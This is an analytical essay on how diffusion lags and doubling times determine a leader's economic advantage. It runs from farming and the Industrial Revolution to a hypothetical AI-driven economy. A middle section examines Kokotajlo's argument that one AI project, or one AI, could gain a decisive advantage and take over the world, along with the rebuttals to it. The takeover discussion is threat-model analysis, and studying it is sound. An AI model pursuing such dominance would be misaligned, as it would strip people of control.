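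Western Europe produced 22 percent of world output in 1700 and 34 percent in 1870. Western Europe and what Maddison calls the Western offshoots (the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) together produced 23 percent in 1700 and 57 percent in 1950, so their output relative to the rest of the world's rose 4.5-fold. Much of the group's growth came from settling other people's land, which the lag formula leaves out.

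Britain's dependence on trade is another reason to doubt that it can be treated as a leader on its own. In *Britain Was Too Small*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson quotes an American Economic Review paper that simulated the Industrial Revolution under different trade conditions. In the simulations, losing the Americas would have made little difference, because Eastern Europe, the Near East and South Asia could have supplied cotton, sugar, corn and timber instead. But if high barriers had cut Britain off from foreign markets and materials in general, its income per person would have risen by 5 percent between the 1760s and the 1850s instead of 45 percent.

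Hanson concludes that the unit of the Industrial Revolution was Western Europe. The simulation partly supports this, because it shows that Britain could not have grown nearly as fast alone. But the substitute suppliers were mostly outside Western Europe, so the economy that Britain depended on was larger than Western Europe's. Britain's doubling time was therefore partly a result of its trade with the followers.

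### How long the gain lasted

In 1820, Britain's output was 16 percent of China's. By 1950 it was 145 percent, a ninefold relative gain over a period when China's output hardly grew. By 1998 it had fallen to 29 percent. China recovered most of more than a century's lost ground in about fifty years because, once it started growing, it grew much faster than Britain ever had.

The high ratio for China was therefore a good guide to how far Britain would pull ahead but not to where the two countries would end up. *British Economic Growth and Development* adds that after 1870 other countries were bound to grow faster than Britain while they caught up, and that the United States had the highest income per person by the early twentieth century. The United States and Germany overtook Britain more by moving workers out of farming and through changes in services than by raising their manufacturing productivity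 relative to Britain's.

### Why descendants give a different answer

In *History of Transition Inequality*, Hanson puts Western Europe's share of world population at about 18 percent in 1500 and 4 percent in 2008. He thinks it unlikely that more than half of people alive today descend from the Western Europeans of 1500, and infers that those Europeans gained a factor of less than 2.5 in descendants.

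The arithmetic is slightly imprecise. Going from 18 to 50 percent is a 2.8-fold increase in share. The lag formula measures gains relative to everyone else, and by that measure the increase is 4.6-fold. Both figures are upper limits that depend on Hanson's guess of one half, and the real gain may be far smaller.

Maddison estimates that Western Europe produced 18 percent of world output in 1500, the same as its share of population, so its people were about as rich as the world average. In 1998 it produced 21 percent. If its share of population was about 4 percent, and both sources cover the same region, output per person was by then around five times the world average.

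Early farmers mostly turned extra output into more people, so ancestry is a reasonable measure of their economic success. Industrial societies turned much of it into higher incomes and eventually had smaller families. Hanson used his counts of descendants to argue that first movers have gained less with each transition, a trend he hoped would continue. The revised European ancestry figures are consistent with that decline, since they make the farmers' advantage larger. But part of the apparent decline arises because counting descendants misses most of what industry produced.

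### Lags for single technologies

There have been too few growth modes to show a trend, but there are many individual technologies to study. In 2026, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo estimated lags for 31 technologies in 139 countries in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a study from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency. The study extends Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn's dataset, adding mobile networks, solar and wind power and electric cars, and uses the method that Comin and Martí Mestieri later developed.

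The method relies on the shape of each country's diffusion curve. With L for their adoption lag, to keep it separate from D, the simplest version of the curve is

y = b1 + b2 × t + b3 × ln(t − τ − L).

Here y is the logarithm of how much a country uses or produces with the technology, t is the year and τ is the year of invention. The last term rises steeply just after a technology arrives and then flattens. Starting later shifts this curve to the right, and the size of the shift gives L. Starting on time but using the technology less shifts it down through b1, which gives adoption intensity. The calculation alternates between estimating the lags and estimating everything else until the estimates stop changing.

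Fink and colleagues report that the average lag fell from 50 years in the period before 1950 to 15 years in the period after 2000. Davidson estimates that frontier economies double about every 30 years, so the ratio of lag to doubling time fell from about 1.7 to 0.5. If that ratio were D/T, a leader would have gained more than threefold in the earlier period and about 40 percent in the later one.

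The 15-year figure does not seem to match the study's own results. The study's only technologies from after 2000 are 3G and 4G mobile networks, which had average lags of 7 and 2 years. The average for all its technologies invented since 1950, weighted by the number of countries, is between 16 and 17 years, so the 15-year figure probably describes a group closer to that one.

Lags also varied widely around the average. Mechanical spindles took 117 years to reach a typical country and steam and motor ships took 119, while the internet took 6. Solar power, invented in 1954, took 56 years, and electric cars took 37. Differences between technologies explain about 58 percent of the variation in lags, compared with 28 percent for differences between countries.

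The estimates are noisy. Fink and colleagues considered them plausible and precise for only 57 percent of 2,233 combinations of country and technology. Their test for plausibility is lenient, because it accepts an adoption date up to ten years before the invention.

### From adoption lags to D

WIPO's *How do new technologies diffuse?*, the report chapter based on the study, defines an adoption lag as the time from a technology's first invention anywhere to its first recorded adoption in a particular country. The diffusion lag, D, is the follower's adoption lag minus the leader's, so a single adoption lag doesn't measure it directly.

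In two examples from Comin and Mestieri Ferrer, Indonesia's diffusion curve for steam and motor ships runs 131 years behind Britain's, and Vietnam's curve for personal computers runs 11 years behind that of the United States. The shipping gap is nearly four doublings at Britain's nineteenth-century pace, while the computer gap is less than 0.4 of a doubling at a 30-year doubling time.

The trends that Fink and colleagues fitted give a broader estimate. For a technology invented in 1820, they imply a typical adoption lag of 39 years in advanced economies and about 93 in developing ones, a gap of 54 years. The gap is 12 years for a technology invented in 1900 and about 3 for one invented in 1950, and the two trend lines meet around 1980. Dividing the three gaps by the leaders' doubling times at those dates gives ratios of about 1.6, 0.4 and 0.1, a steeper fall than the one from 1.7 to 0.5.

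These estimates almost certainly understate the gaps for the poorest countries, which have usable data for far fewer technologies. WIPO finds that advanced economies typically adopted technologies 20 to 80 years before the global average and that African countries adopted most of them 10 to 50 years or more after it. That can't be true of cellphones, whose average lag is 14 years, but it shows how much of the difference between countries a fitted line can hide. For technologies invented after 1990, the trend reverses slightly and lags fall faster in advanced economies, but this is based on only 12 estimates for those economies.

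The arrival of a technology is also a much smaller event than the start of a growth mode. Railways, telegraphs and steel reached a typical country 50 to 80 years after their invention, but China and India didn't begin sustained fast growth until about 180 years after Britain. A forecaster who used the lag of any single industrial technology as D would have expected sustained fast growth in both countries to begin in the nineteenth century.

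Part of the explanation is how heavily countries used the technologies they had. Fink and colleagues estimate average adoption intensity in developing economies at 53 percent of the advanced level, almost the same as Comin and Mestieri Ferrer found for non-Western countries in their older data. It was about 24 percent for cars, 28 percent for telephones and 44 percent for the internet. A shorter delay can come with lighter use. Vietnam got computers after a far shorter delay than Indonesia got modern ships, but it used them only about a fifth as heavily as the United States relative to the size of its economy, while Indonesia used ships about two fifths as heavily as Britain.

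Mobile networks appear to break this pattern, with intensities in developing economies of 110 percent for 2G, 98 percent for 3G and 135 percent for 4G. Fink and colleagues see this as evidence that poorer countries leapfrogged fixed telephone lines. But the data for these three technologies count people who live within reach of a network, whether or not they use it or can afford a phone. This makes the data good evidence of coverage but weak evidence of how much people produced using the networks.

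The last table collects the historical ratios. The ranges are wide mainly because different choices of leader, follower and doubling time answer different questions.

| Comparison | D (years) | T (years) | D/T | Choice behind the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming, Near East to north-west Europe | 3,000 | 900 | 3.3 | World average for T, which partly reflects the slow spread itself |
| The same, with local growth | 3,000 | 20–24 | 125–150 | Growth on open land, which really stopped after about 4 doublings |
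| Industry, Britain to Belgium and Germany | 50–100 | 68, then 34 | 0.7–2.2 | Britain's own growth, starting in 1770 |
| The same, with world growth | 50–100 | 15 | 3.3–6.7 | World average from years when followers were catching up |
| Industry, Britain to China and India | 180 | 45 on average | 4 | Followers' start dated to 1950 from total output |
| Single technologies, before 1950 | 50 | 30 | 1.7 | Lag counted from invention, so longer than D |
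| Single technologies, "after 2000" | 15 | 30 | 0.5 | The same, with a doubtful date label |
| Advanced to developing economies, 1820 inventions | 54 | 34 | 1.6 | Gap between fitted trends |
| Advanced to developing economies, 1950 inventions | 3 | 30 | 0.1 | The same, with the poorest countries thinly covered |

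## Does the lag shrink when growth speeds up?

An economy that doubles every 30 years completes half a doubling during a 15-year lag. If AI cut the doubling time to one year and the lag stayed at 15 years, the leader's economy would double fifteen times before anyone else began. If the lag also fell thirtyfold, to six months, the leader would get the same half doubling, and growth would be no more local than it is now. The table shows both extremes and two cases in between for a country that starts with a quarter of world output. It ignores growth elsewhere during the lag.

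| Change in the lag when growth speeds up thirtyfold | New lag | Doublings during the lag | Leader's final share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls thirtyfold | 6 months | 0.5 | 32% |
| Falls tenfold | 18 months | 1.5 | 49% |
| Falls threefold | 5 years | 5 | 91% |
| Stays the same | 15 years | 15 | over 99.9% |

A footnote in Forethought's essay gives an example in which the lag stays the same as growth speeds up. If one country's output is 50 percent larger than another's and both grow at 3 percent a year, the larger one is 14 years ahead. Suppose both speed up along the same path until their outputs double every two years. The larger country is still 14 years ahead, but 14 years is now seven doublings, so its output is 128 times the other's.

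### Why Hanson expected smaller advantages

Hanson thought that first movers had gained less with each transition. *History of Transition Inequality* begins with the first multicellular organisms, probably a tiny lineage, whose descendants came to dominate much of life on Earth. Later, at most a few thousand people became the ancestors of everyone now alive. The first farmers gained less than that, and the first industrial societies less still. The next day, in *Outside View of Singularity*, Hanson offered three possible reasons for the decline.

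Each doubling of the economy now spans fewer generations. If a generation is 25 years, the forager economy took 10,000 generations to double, the farming economy 36, and the industrial economy less than one. The number of generations matters because chance alone eventually wipes out most family lines in a population that barely grows, as Overcoming Bias' *Natural Genocide* explains. Hanson reasoned that if a first mover's advantage lasts for a fixed fraction of a doubling time, it now covers fewer generations, so one lineage has less time to replace another.

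Hanson supposes that the lag shrinks in step with the doubling time, but gives no argument for it. If he is right, the lag ratio is fixed, and the leader's output grows by the same factor during the lag in every transition, however few generations the lag contains. A lag of fewer generations can explain why first movers left relatively fewer descendants, but it can't show that fast growth spreads quickly enough to keep the leader's economic gain small.

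Hanson's second reason is that people have become better at sharing information. When a group can't pass on what it knows, its innovation spreads mainly because its members displace everyone else, as early farmers did across most of Europe. When others can learn the innovation, they survive and grow too. This is a good reason to expect shorter lags, but they would come from better communication rather than faster growth. The lag ratio would hold steady through a sixtyfold jump in growth only if communication happened to improve by about the same factor.

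The third is that societies depend on each other over larger areas, which makes it harder for them to displace one another. Hanson's example is Britain, which gained little on the rest of Western Europe. Interdependence protects the leader's trading partners, but it doesn't shorten the lag for outsiders. It also makes the leading group larger, so the group needs fewer doublings, or none, to reach half of world output.

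Hanson considered the trends towards sharing and interdependence fairly robust, and he concluded that the next transition would bring only moderate inequality.

### What shortened past lags?

Agarwal and Gort (2001), in *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986*, measured how long the companies that introduced 46 major new products in the United States had the market to themselves. The average time before competitors entered fell from almost 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986.

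Lags between countries fell too, and Comin and Mestieri Ferrer found that they fell more in poor countries than in rich ones.

Growth in the leading economies did not speed up as the lag shrank. According to Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), output per person at the frontier has grown at a constant rate for 150 years. Britain's total output doubled no faster at the end of the twentieth century than in the middle of the nineteenth. At a doubling time of 30 years, the interval that Agarwal and Gort measured fell from slightly more than one doubling time to about a ninth of one.

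So faster growth can't have shortened these lags. Agarwal and Gort attribute the change largely to easier transfer of knowledge and skills between companies, and partly to larger markets. This supports Hanson's point about sharing information. It is encouraging for followers that lags can fall tenfold without faster growth, but we can't infer from this how much lags would fall if growth did accelerate.

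Comparing farming with industry looks more like a test of whether faster growth shortens the lag, since the lag and the doubling time both fell enormously between them while the lag ratio changed much less. But the ratio for farming is very weak evidence, and people had also invented writing, printing and ocean-going ships in the meantime, so the comparison can't separate the effect of growth from the effect of communication.

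Better communication may also shorten the lag less than it once did. A technical document can now be sent anywhere in seconds, so most of the remaining delay must come from learning to use a technology, paying for it, building it and getting permission. AI could shorten the learning. *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth after AI* gives the example of a Nigerian chemical plant that lacks engineers and could ask an AI system instead. Latham-Proença hopes for this effect but doubts it would outweigh expensive machines, low wages and unreliable electricity.

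### Kokotajlo's argument for a lag that barely moves

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, took the opposite view from Hanson. A soft takeoff is a gradual transition to advanced AI, spread over years and many projects. Kokotajlo accepted Christiano's forecast that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, but argued that there was still at least a 30 percent chance that one AI project, or one AI, would become able to take over the world. Many people had inferred from the same forecast that no single project could get far ahead.

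Kokotajlo claimed that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest nation would have had at least a 400-point advantage in Elo, the chess rating system, over the entire world of thirty years earlier. That advantage means about a 90 percent chance of winning. His examples included the Germany of 1939 against the world of 1910, and the best fleets of 1850, which iron-hulled steamships had made obsolete by 1860. A thirty-year lead would therefore have been enough to conquer the world, although no country ever had one. If everything happens 10 to 100 times faster, the equivalent lead is 0.3 to 3 years.

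Kokotajlo considered leads of that size quite achievable. He expected leaks and spying to become only slightly faster, since people would still work in companies and governments and use much the same internet. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union needed four more years to build its first bomb. He also did not expect investors to become 10 or 100 times less patient. DeepMind, the AI company owned by Google's parent, was then losing something like a billion dollars a year and had never made a profit.

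In other words, the doubling time T would fall a great deal and the diffusion lag D hardly at all. Kokotajlo imagined a leading company that stops publishing, starts a year ahead and is still six months ahead midway through the transition. He equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution, but if the transition is 10 to 100 times as fast, six months corresponds to 5 to 50 years. It would amount to his thirty-year lead only if the transition were at least 60 times as fast.

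A commenter pointed out that the thirty-year figure also depends on size. It came from comparing great powers with the world. An AI project spending a billion dollars a year was about a hundred-thousandth of the world economy, so it would need nearly seventeen doublings to match everyone else. Thirty years was about two doublings at Hanson's industrial pace and slightly less than one at Britain's. Kokotajlo replied that takeovers don't require economic size, since Cortés had far less than a hundred-thousandth of Mexico's income when he landed. That may be true of conquest, but a project that has to win by growing would still need the nearly seventeen doublings.

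### The mistake he found

Within months Kokotajlo decided that there was a serious flaw in his argument that a project could keep its lead for several years. He had treated the number of ideas that a project had and its rivals lacked as if it were the same thing as the project's lead in months or years. If everyone finds ideas ten times faster, the same number of secret ideas gives a project only a tenth as much lead time.

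In his toy model, several projects discover ideas. Each project can publish an idea, which gives everyone access to it, or hoard it, so that others have to find it themselves. A project with access to more ideas discovers new ones faster.

If every project keeps all its ideas to itself, the leader has more ideas to build on, so it finds new ones faster and its lead in ideas keeps growing, but its lead in clock time stays the same. The same happens with Kokotajlo's two identical cars, which enter a highway ramp three seconds apart and are still three seconds apart at the top.

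Now suppose the leader makes only 10 percent of its new discoveries itself and gets the rest from public research. Kokotajlo compared the public research to a strong wind that pushes both cars equally and provides most of their acceleration. The distance between them grows a little, but the rear car soon covers it in much less than three seconds. Keeping a three-year lead throughout a fast transition would then be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years during the twentieth century.

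Kokotajlo still thought that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough for dominance and that leads of this length were fairly common. But he no longer believed that a project could easily keep such a lead while the world around it sped up.

### Two ways for ideas to arrive ten times faster

Kokotajlo's correction shows that the lead shrinks in clock time, but a shorter lead can still be worth as many doublings. Suppose there are 1,000 public ideas, a stock that doubles every ten years, and the leader has another 100 secret ones. A follower with only the public ideas will match the leader's current total when the public stock reaches 1,100, which takes about 16 months, or 0.14 of a doubling.

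Ideas could start to arrive ten times faster either because the public stock is ten times larger and still doubles every ten years, or because the same stock now doubles every year.

| | Public ideas | Doubling time | Follower's delay | Delay in doublings | Leader's extra ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 1,000 | 10 years | 16 months | 0.14 | 10% |
| Larger stock | 10,000 | 10 years | 7 weeks | 0.014 | 1% |
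| Shorter doubling time | 1,000 | 1 year | 7 weeks | 0.14 | 10% |

The follower's delay falls to about seven weeks either way. With a larger stock, the leader's 100 secrets hardly matter any more. With a shorter doubling time, they matter exactly as much as before. In general, if P is the number of public ideas and H is the number that the leader hoards,

D/T = log2(1 + H/P).

The doubling time no longer appears on the right-hand side. Speeding everyone up equally shortens the lead in clock time but doesn't change the ratio, which depends on the amount of hoarded knowledge relative to what everyone else knows.

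This lets us put numbers on Kokotajlo's example. If the leader always keeps 10 percent of its new ideas secret, its secret stock settles at a ninth of the public stock, a lead of 0.15 doublings however fast growth is. For the leader to keep a three-year lead while the doubling time falls from 15 years to one, its secret stock would have to rise from 15 percent of the public stock to 700 percent.

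When he retracted the argument, Kokotajlo suggested that a corporation making 30 percent of the strategically relevant progress at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably still be able to dominate. In this model, 30 percent gives a lead of about half a doubling. For a lead of two doublings, equal to thirty years of growth at Hanson's industrial pace, the company would have to make and keep secret three quarters of the new ideas.

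Kokotajlo's 2019 essay addressed the objection that one project can't out-innovate the rest of the world combined. He replied that it wouldn't need to, because it could use everyone's public ideas as well as its own. The formula implies that this reply works for a small lead but not for a lead of one doubling, which takes as many secret ideas as there are public ones. The project would then have to discover about as much as everyone else, unless rivals also hid their work from each other. In that case, it would only have to outpace each of them separately.

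### Why Christiano distinguished countries from companies

Christiano agreed that a major power might pull ahead of others technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that this would tend to take less time as progress accelerated. He did not think a company could do the same. A company that keeps its technology to itself gives up revenue it could spend on more research and computers, so it falls behind companies that sell theirs. To have more computing power than everyone else combined, a project would need a large fraction of the world's spending, and Christiano thought that by then it would look more like a coalition of states.

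Fast growth makes this objection stronger, even though it also makes three years of secrecy more valuable. A company that lives on a fixed budget for three years shrinks by about 7 percent relative to an economy that doubles every 30 years. If the economy doubles every year, the company shrinks to an eighth of its initial size relative to the economy. Investors who could afford the project at the beginning might be far too poor to fund it at the end.

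Kokotajlo came to accept much of this, but he saw two ways around it. A company can sell the use of its technology without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. A government can tax the whole fast-growing economy to pay for a secret project, so the project's budget grows as fast as the economy. He also thought a company might gain control of a government through lobbying, in which case it wouldn't need to outgrow anyone.

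A country has a further advantage over a company in the idea model because much more research takes place inside it, so it could hoard a larger share of the ideas it uses. The United States or China might plausibly make half of the new discoveries it uses, which very few companies could do. But a country also has many more people who could leak them.

### Would copying speed up too?

An AI economy that doubles every year resembles the last row of the table of ideas, because its doubling time is shorter. If everyone's research speeds up together, the lag ratio shouldn't change, but followers are at risk if the leader speeds up first.

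Kokotajlo and Davidson disagreed about this in the comments on Forethought's essay in 2025. Kokotajlo again argued that people copy technology at a human pace. If one country's progress ran at 100 times the normal speed, foreign engineers would still take about as long as they do today to reverse-engineer its products. Davidson saw no reason why AI would speed up invention more than copying, since someone copying a technology has extra clues, such as the product itself.

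Davidson was imagining follower countries that had powerful AI of their own, while Kokotajlo was imagining followers without it. Kokotajlo agreed that if Germany, France and Brazil each had a superintelligent workforce, technology might spread almost 100 times faster too.

If copying a technology takes a fixed amount of work, the lag ratio is proportional to the leader's speed divided by the follower's. Suppose the leader works 100 times faster than today. The ratio stays the same if the follower also works 100 times faster, rises tenfold if the follower works 10 times faster, and rises a hundredfold if the follower doesn't speed up at all. The last case is close to what Kokotajlo assumed in 2019.

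The gap in speed between leader and followers depends on how fast AI improves. In the *AI 2027* scenario, which Kokotajlo called his "extremely unconfident best guess", a project's research speed late in the transition is roughly 100 times what it was six months earlier. A country six months behind in AI would then be copying at about a hundredth of the leader's speed. Davidson conceded that followers might well be too slow in such a scenario. But he expected the burst of software progress to run out. Followers would then have nearly equal AI and perhaps years of industrial growth left to catch up. Competing American companies might also sell their best AI abroad in the meantime. Kokotajlo expected industrial growth to begin before the software progress ended, and to be so fast that a six-month lead would be decisive.

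Davidson's reasoning about copying seems right for followers with comparable AI, and Kokotajlo's seems right for followers without it. On either view, the lag ratio would probably be highest early in the transition, when the leader's AI can do research that no other AI can.

Even followers with equally good AI would face some delays that AI doesn't shorten. Suppose that 12 years of a 15-year lag consist of work that speeds up thirtyfold, while the other three are spent waiting for permits, trained staff or power lines and don't shrink. The lag falls to 3.4 years. If the doubling time falls from 30 years to one, the ratio of lag to doubling time rises from 0.5 to 3.4, even though four fifths of the original lag sped up as much as growth did.

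Latham-Proença's technical note contains the most explicit argument that the lag shrinks. A firm automates a task when a machine becomes cheaper than a worker. If machines cost ten times as much relative to workers in a poor country as in a rich one, the poor country automates the task only after the cost of machines has fallen by another factor of ten, which takes 3.3 halvings. The lag is therefore ten years if the cost halves every three years, and 3.3 years if it halves every year. The time the leading countries need to automate their own economies shrinks by the same factor, so the lag remains the same fraction of that time.

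However, the length of the transition and the doubling time depend on different things. In the note, a fully automated economy's growth rate depends on how much it invests and how much its machines produce, and a separate assumption sets that rate at 18 percent a year. At that rate, a ten-year lag is 2.6 doublings. If machine costs fall twice as fast, the lag shrinks to five years, or 1.3 doublings. If costs fall at the original pace but the automated economy grows at 30 percent a year, the lag is still ten years, which is now 4.3 doublings. So faster declines in machine costs help followers catch the leader sooner, while faster growth after automation leaves them further behind during the same lag.

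The note also assumes that adopting a machine has no fixed costs and that its price falls equally fast everywhere. Latham-Proença expects enormous returns to speed up adoption by firms that are slow because they have little to gain. But those returns may do little where firms lack electricity, skilled workers or foreign currency, or where manufacturers sell their limited supply of machines to high-wage countries first. In that last case, faster growth in the leading economies could even lengthen the lag, because firms there would outbid everyone else for the machines.

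## How fast could an AI economy double, and would the pace hold?

Forecasts of an AI economy's doubling time range from almost thirty years to one week. The long estimates mostly come from economists forecasting GDP, while the short ones come from people who calculate how quickly machines could build more machines, or who extrapolate from past jumps in growth. The table converts yearly growth into doubling times and shows how many doublings a leader would complete during a two-year lag.

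| Yearly growth | Doubling time | Doublings in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (economists' median forecast for the US) | 28 years | 0.07 |
| 3.5% (their median for 2050 if AI advances rapidly) | 20 years | 0.1 |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 0.3 |
| 15% | 5 years | 0.4 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 0.8 |
| 100% | 1 year | 2 |
| 300% | 6 months | 4 |
| Hanson's slower figure | 1 month | 24 |
| Hanson's faster figure | 1 week | 104 |

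In his 2021 report, Davidson defined explosive growth as world output rising by more than 30 percent a year. Even at 30 percent, a leader would need a lag of more than two and a half years to double its relative size.

### Why most economists expect little acceleration

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked academic economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, forecasters with strong track records and members of the public to forecast US economic growth. The median forecast in every group was 2.5 percent a year, slightly above the 2 percent typical of official and private forecasts.

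Economists and AI experts also gave forecasts for a scenario in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, at no greater cost than a human worker. The economists' forecasts hardly changed. According to Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*, their median forecast for annual growth was 3.3 percent for 2030 and 3.5 percent for 2050. AI experts forecast 3.7 and 5.3 percent. Even at 5.3 percent, the economy would take 13 years to double.

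The economists' reasons included past growth rates, slow adoption, demographic change, policy responses and shortages of infrastructure. Another common reason was that sectors AI barely affects could hold back overall growth. If manufactured goods become very cheap while personal care does not, care takes up a growing share of spending, and its slow growth has a larger effect on the overall rate.

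Some published estimates are lower still. Karger and colleagues cite Daron Acemoglu, who puts AI's contribution to productivity growth at about 0.07 percentage points a year because most of the tasks now exposed to AI are of low value, hard to automate reliably, or both. In an economy growing at 2 percent, that would shorten the doubling time from 35 years to 34. The economics blog Conversable Economist reports that the OECD's 2026 estimates range from 0.2 to 1.3 points a year over the next decade. The highest would cut the doubling time to 21 years.

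Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, objects that one widely cited estimate of this kind in effect freezes AI at its 2023 abilities for ten years. That is a fair objection to forecasts based on what AI could do at the time of writing, but it doesn't apply to the survey, where economists accepted very capable AI for the sake of argument and still expected modest growth. Karger and colleagues found that disagreement about the long run came mostly from different beliefs about how such AI would affect the economy, and much less from different beliefs about how fast AI would improve.

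If the economists are right, how quickly AI spreads between countries hardly matters. Over a fifteen-year lag, a leader growing at 3.5 percent a year while everyone else grows at 2.5 percent would expand its economy by only 16 percent relative to theirs.

### How quickly machines could build more machines

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, gets a far shorter doubling time by assuming that AI and robots do all the work needed for industrial production. Building many more factories today would achieve little, because there wouldn't be workers to staff them. Americans therefore consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most investment replaces worn-out equipment. An economy that could build robots to do the work could reinvest much more, and its growth would depend on how fast its equipment could produce more equipment.

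To estimate that speed, Binder uses US government tables of what each of about 400 industries buys from the others, along with data on how much equipment each industry needs and how quickly it wears out. The idea is easiest to see with a single industry. Let a be the share of output that production itself uses up, k the equipment needed per unit of yearly output, and d the share of equipment that wears out each year. If the industry reinvests everything else, it grows at the continuous rate

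g = (1 − a)/k − d.

With a = 0.5, k = 0.75 and d = 0.1, g is 0.57 and output doubles in 1.2 years. The full calculation treats all the industries together and finds the mix that can grow fastest.

Binder's technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, adds the complications one at a time. Each row of the table below includes those above it.

| What the calculation includes | Doubling time, plants running day and night with normal stoppages | Doubling time, plants never stopping |
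|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 10 months | 6 months |
| The cost of robots and computers | 11 months | 7 months |
| Doubled equipment needs in mining and fuel extraction | 12 months | 7 months |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 14 months | 9 months |
| Some output going to consumption | 26 months | 15 months |

Consumption makes the largest difference to the doubling time and is the hardest factor to predict. Binder thinks countries and companies would reinvest most of their output to keep up with rivals, and estimates that output would double every 20 months if they reinvested half.

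The cost of robots limits growth less than one might expect, because a $30,000 robot that replaces a $30-an-hour worker around the clock pays for itself in about six weeks. But Binder overstates this in writing that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and computers would not significantly affect growth. In the series' own figures, such an increase lengthens the doubling time from about 11 months to 18.

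In his Forethought essay, Davidson also estimates a doubling time of about a year soon after human-level AI. The technical series lists several other studies with similar results. They all assume full automation, the assumption economists are most likely to doubt, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

Binder argues that a few tasks machines can't do would not prevent rapid growth. If people still had to perform one task in twenty, workers released from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold, or 4.3 doublings, before labour ran short. A country with a quarter of world output would need to grow only threefold relative to the rest of the world, or 1.6 doublings, to produce half. So if the argument is right, the labour shortage would come too late to stop a leading country from becoming dominant. The argument assumes that the released workers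 can learn the remaining task and are willing to do it.

Binder and the economists differ partly because they measure different things. Binder counts physical output and doesn't convert it into GDP, because the prices of manufactured goods would collapse. Steel and machinery could double every year while GDP, which includes many services, grew much more slowly. If the lag formula uses Binder's doubling time, the starting share should therefore be the leader's share of world industrial production, which may be quite different from its share of GDP.

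### Could it double in weeks?

A one-year doubling time assumes that robots work in factories designed for people. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how much faster growth could be if companies redesigned production using only existing or past methods. They could do without offices and build cheaper machines that wear out sooner, since a machine designed to last 30 years would spend most of its life in an economy much larger than the one it was built for. They could also return to older methods, such as those of a 1947 steel mill, which needed more workers but less machinery per ton of steel than a modern one. That becomes an advantage once robot labour is cheap. With these changes, Binder's central range for the doubling time is four to eight months, before subtracting anything for consumption.

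The fourth part looks for a physical limit. A growing economy has to build new power plants with energy from its existing ones, so it can't double much faster than a power system can generate as much energy as it took to build. Binder designs a solar power system to last one year instead of the usual 25, and includes transmission, storage and the factories that make the parts. *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts the shortest possible doubling time of such a system between ten days and a month. The design needs some technology that nobody has yet deployed at scale, and robots or computer chips might take longer to reproduce than solar panels.

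Hanson's range of a week to a month is very similar, but he reached it by assuming that the next jump in growth would be as large as the last two. In the IEEE Spectrum article, he also gave economic reasons to expect a big jump. Factories can produce machine workers much faster than families can raise and educate human ones, which he thought could by itself double or quadruple growth. The cost of computing has long fallen faster than the economy has grown, so the cost of a computer-based workforce would fall quickly too. A larger computer industry would also innovate faster. If the transition were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, he expected output to be doubling yearly within three years of the first clear departure from trend, and then to grow perhaps a millionfold over the next two years. That is about 20 doublings, or one every five weeks.

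These reasons support much faster growth, but they don't favor a doubling time of weeks over one of months or years. The energy calculation shows only that one important sector wouldn't rule out weeks. For an industrial economy that had automated all its work, the best-supported estimate is one to two years. Several months is plausible after companies have redesigned their factories.

### AI research can speed up long before the economy does

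AI software can improve without new factories. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* explains that this improvement can sustain itself if doubling the research effort on algorithms, with the same number of chips, at least doubles the algorithms' quality. Each improvement then provides enough extra AI research to produce the next. Based on estimates from past research, there is a good chance that this condition holds, at least until the process runs into other limits.

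AI could therefore become many times more capable while the output of steel and electricity barely changed. A mild version of this has already happened. Binder notes that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code, but Karger and colleagues report that AI's effect on the whole economy is still hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. The lag ratio uses the economy's doubling time, which would not necessarily become ten times shorter if research ran ten times faster.

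Even after full automation, the economy would grow slowly at first because its current mix of goods is poorly suited to fast growth. Machinery is about 1 percent of US output today and would be 17 percent in Binder's fastest-growing mix. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models a planner who redirects investment as quickly as possible without letting consumption fall below its present level. If the planner reinvests up to half of output and new plants take half a year to build, energy production takes 4.3 years to double, then 2.3 years to double again. Binder treats energy as the best single indicator of the economy's size.

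Binder says that a two-year head start "in a doubling economy means four times the production", but with a slow start, the leader would probably have completed less than half a doubling when the followers began. The gap would keep widening for several years because the followers would go through the same slow start. It would reach fourfold only if the leader's output eventually doubled every year. With half of output reinvested and a doubling time of 20 months, a two-year lead would mean 2.3 times the production.

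### When each doubling takes less time than the last

In Binder's first calculation, the doubling time eventually settles because the technology never improves. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews economic models in which machines take over almost all work. In these models, automating production alone greatly raises the growth rate. Automating research as well makes growth accelerate, because the machines improve themselves.

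Davidson expects acceleration too. Today, a richer country can't simply turn its extra output into extra workers. With human-level AI and capable robots it could, and those workers would produce more output and more ideas. His essay in Forethought illustrates the result with the equation

Y(t) = Y0/(1 − kY0t),

where Y0 is the economy's output at the start, t is time and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times output, so an economy that has doubled in size also grows twice as fast, and its next doubling takes half as long.

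Output in this equation reaches infinity at time 1/(kY0). No real economy can do that, so the equation can describe only a limited period, but the impossible date makes the size of a lead easy to work out. Output is inversely proportional to the time left until that date. To double its output, the leader has to use up half of the remaining time. If its next doubling takes T, the remaining time is therefore 2T. An identical economy that is D years behind has 2T + D left, so the leader is larger by a factor of

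(2T + D)/(2T) = 1 + D/(2T).

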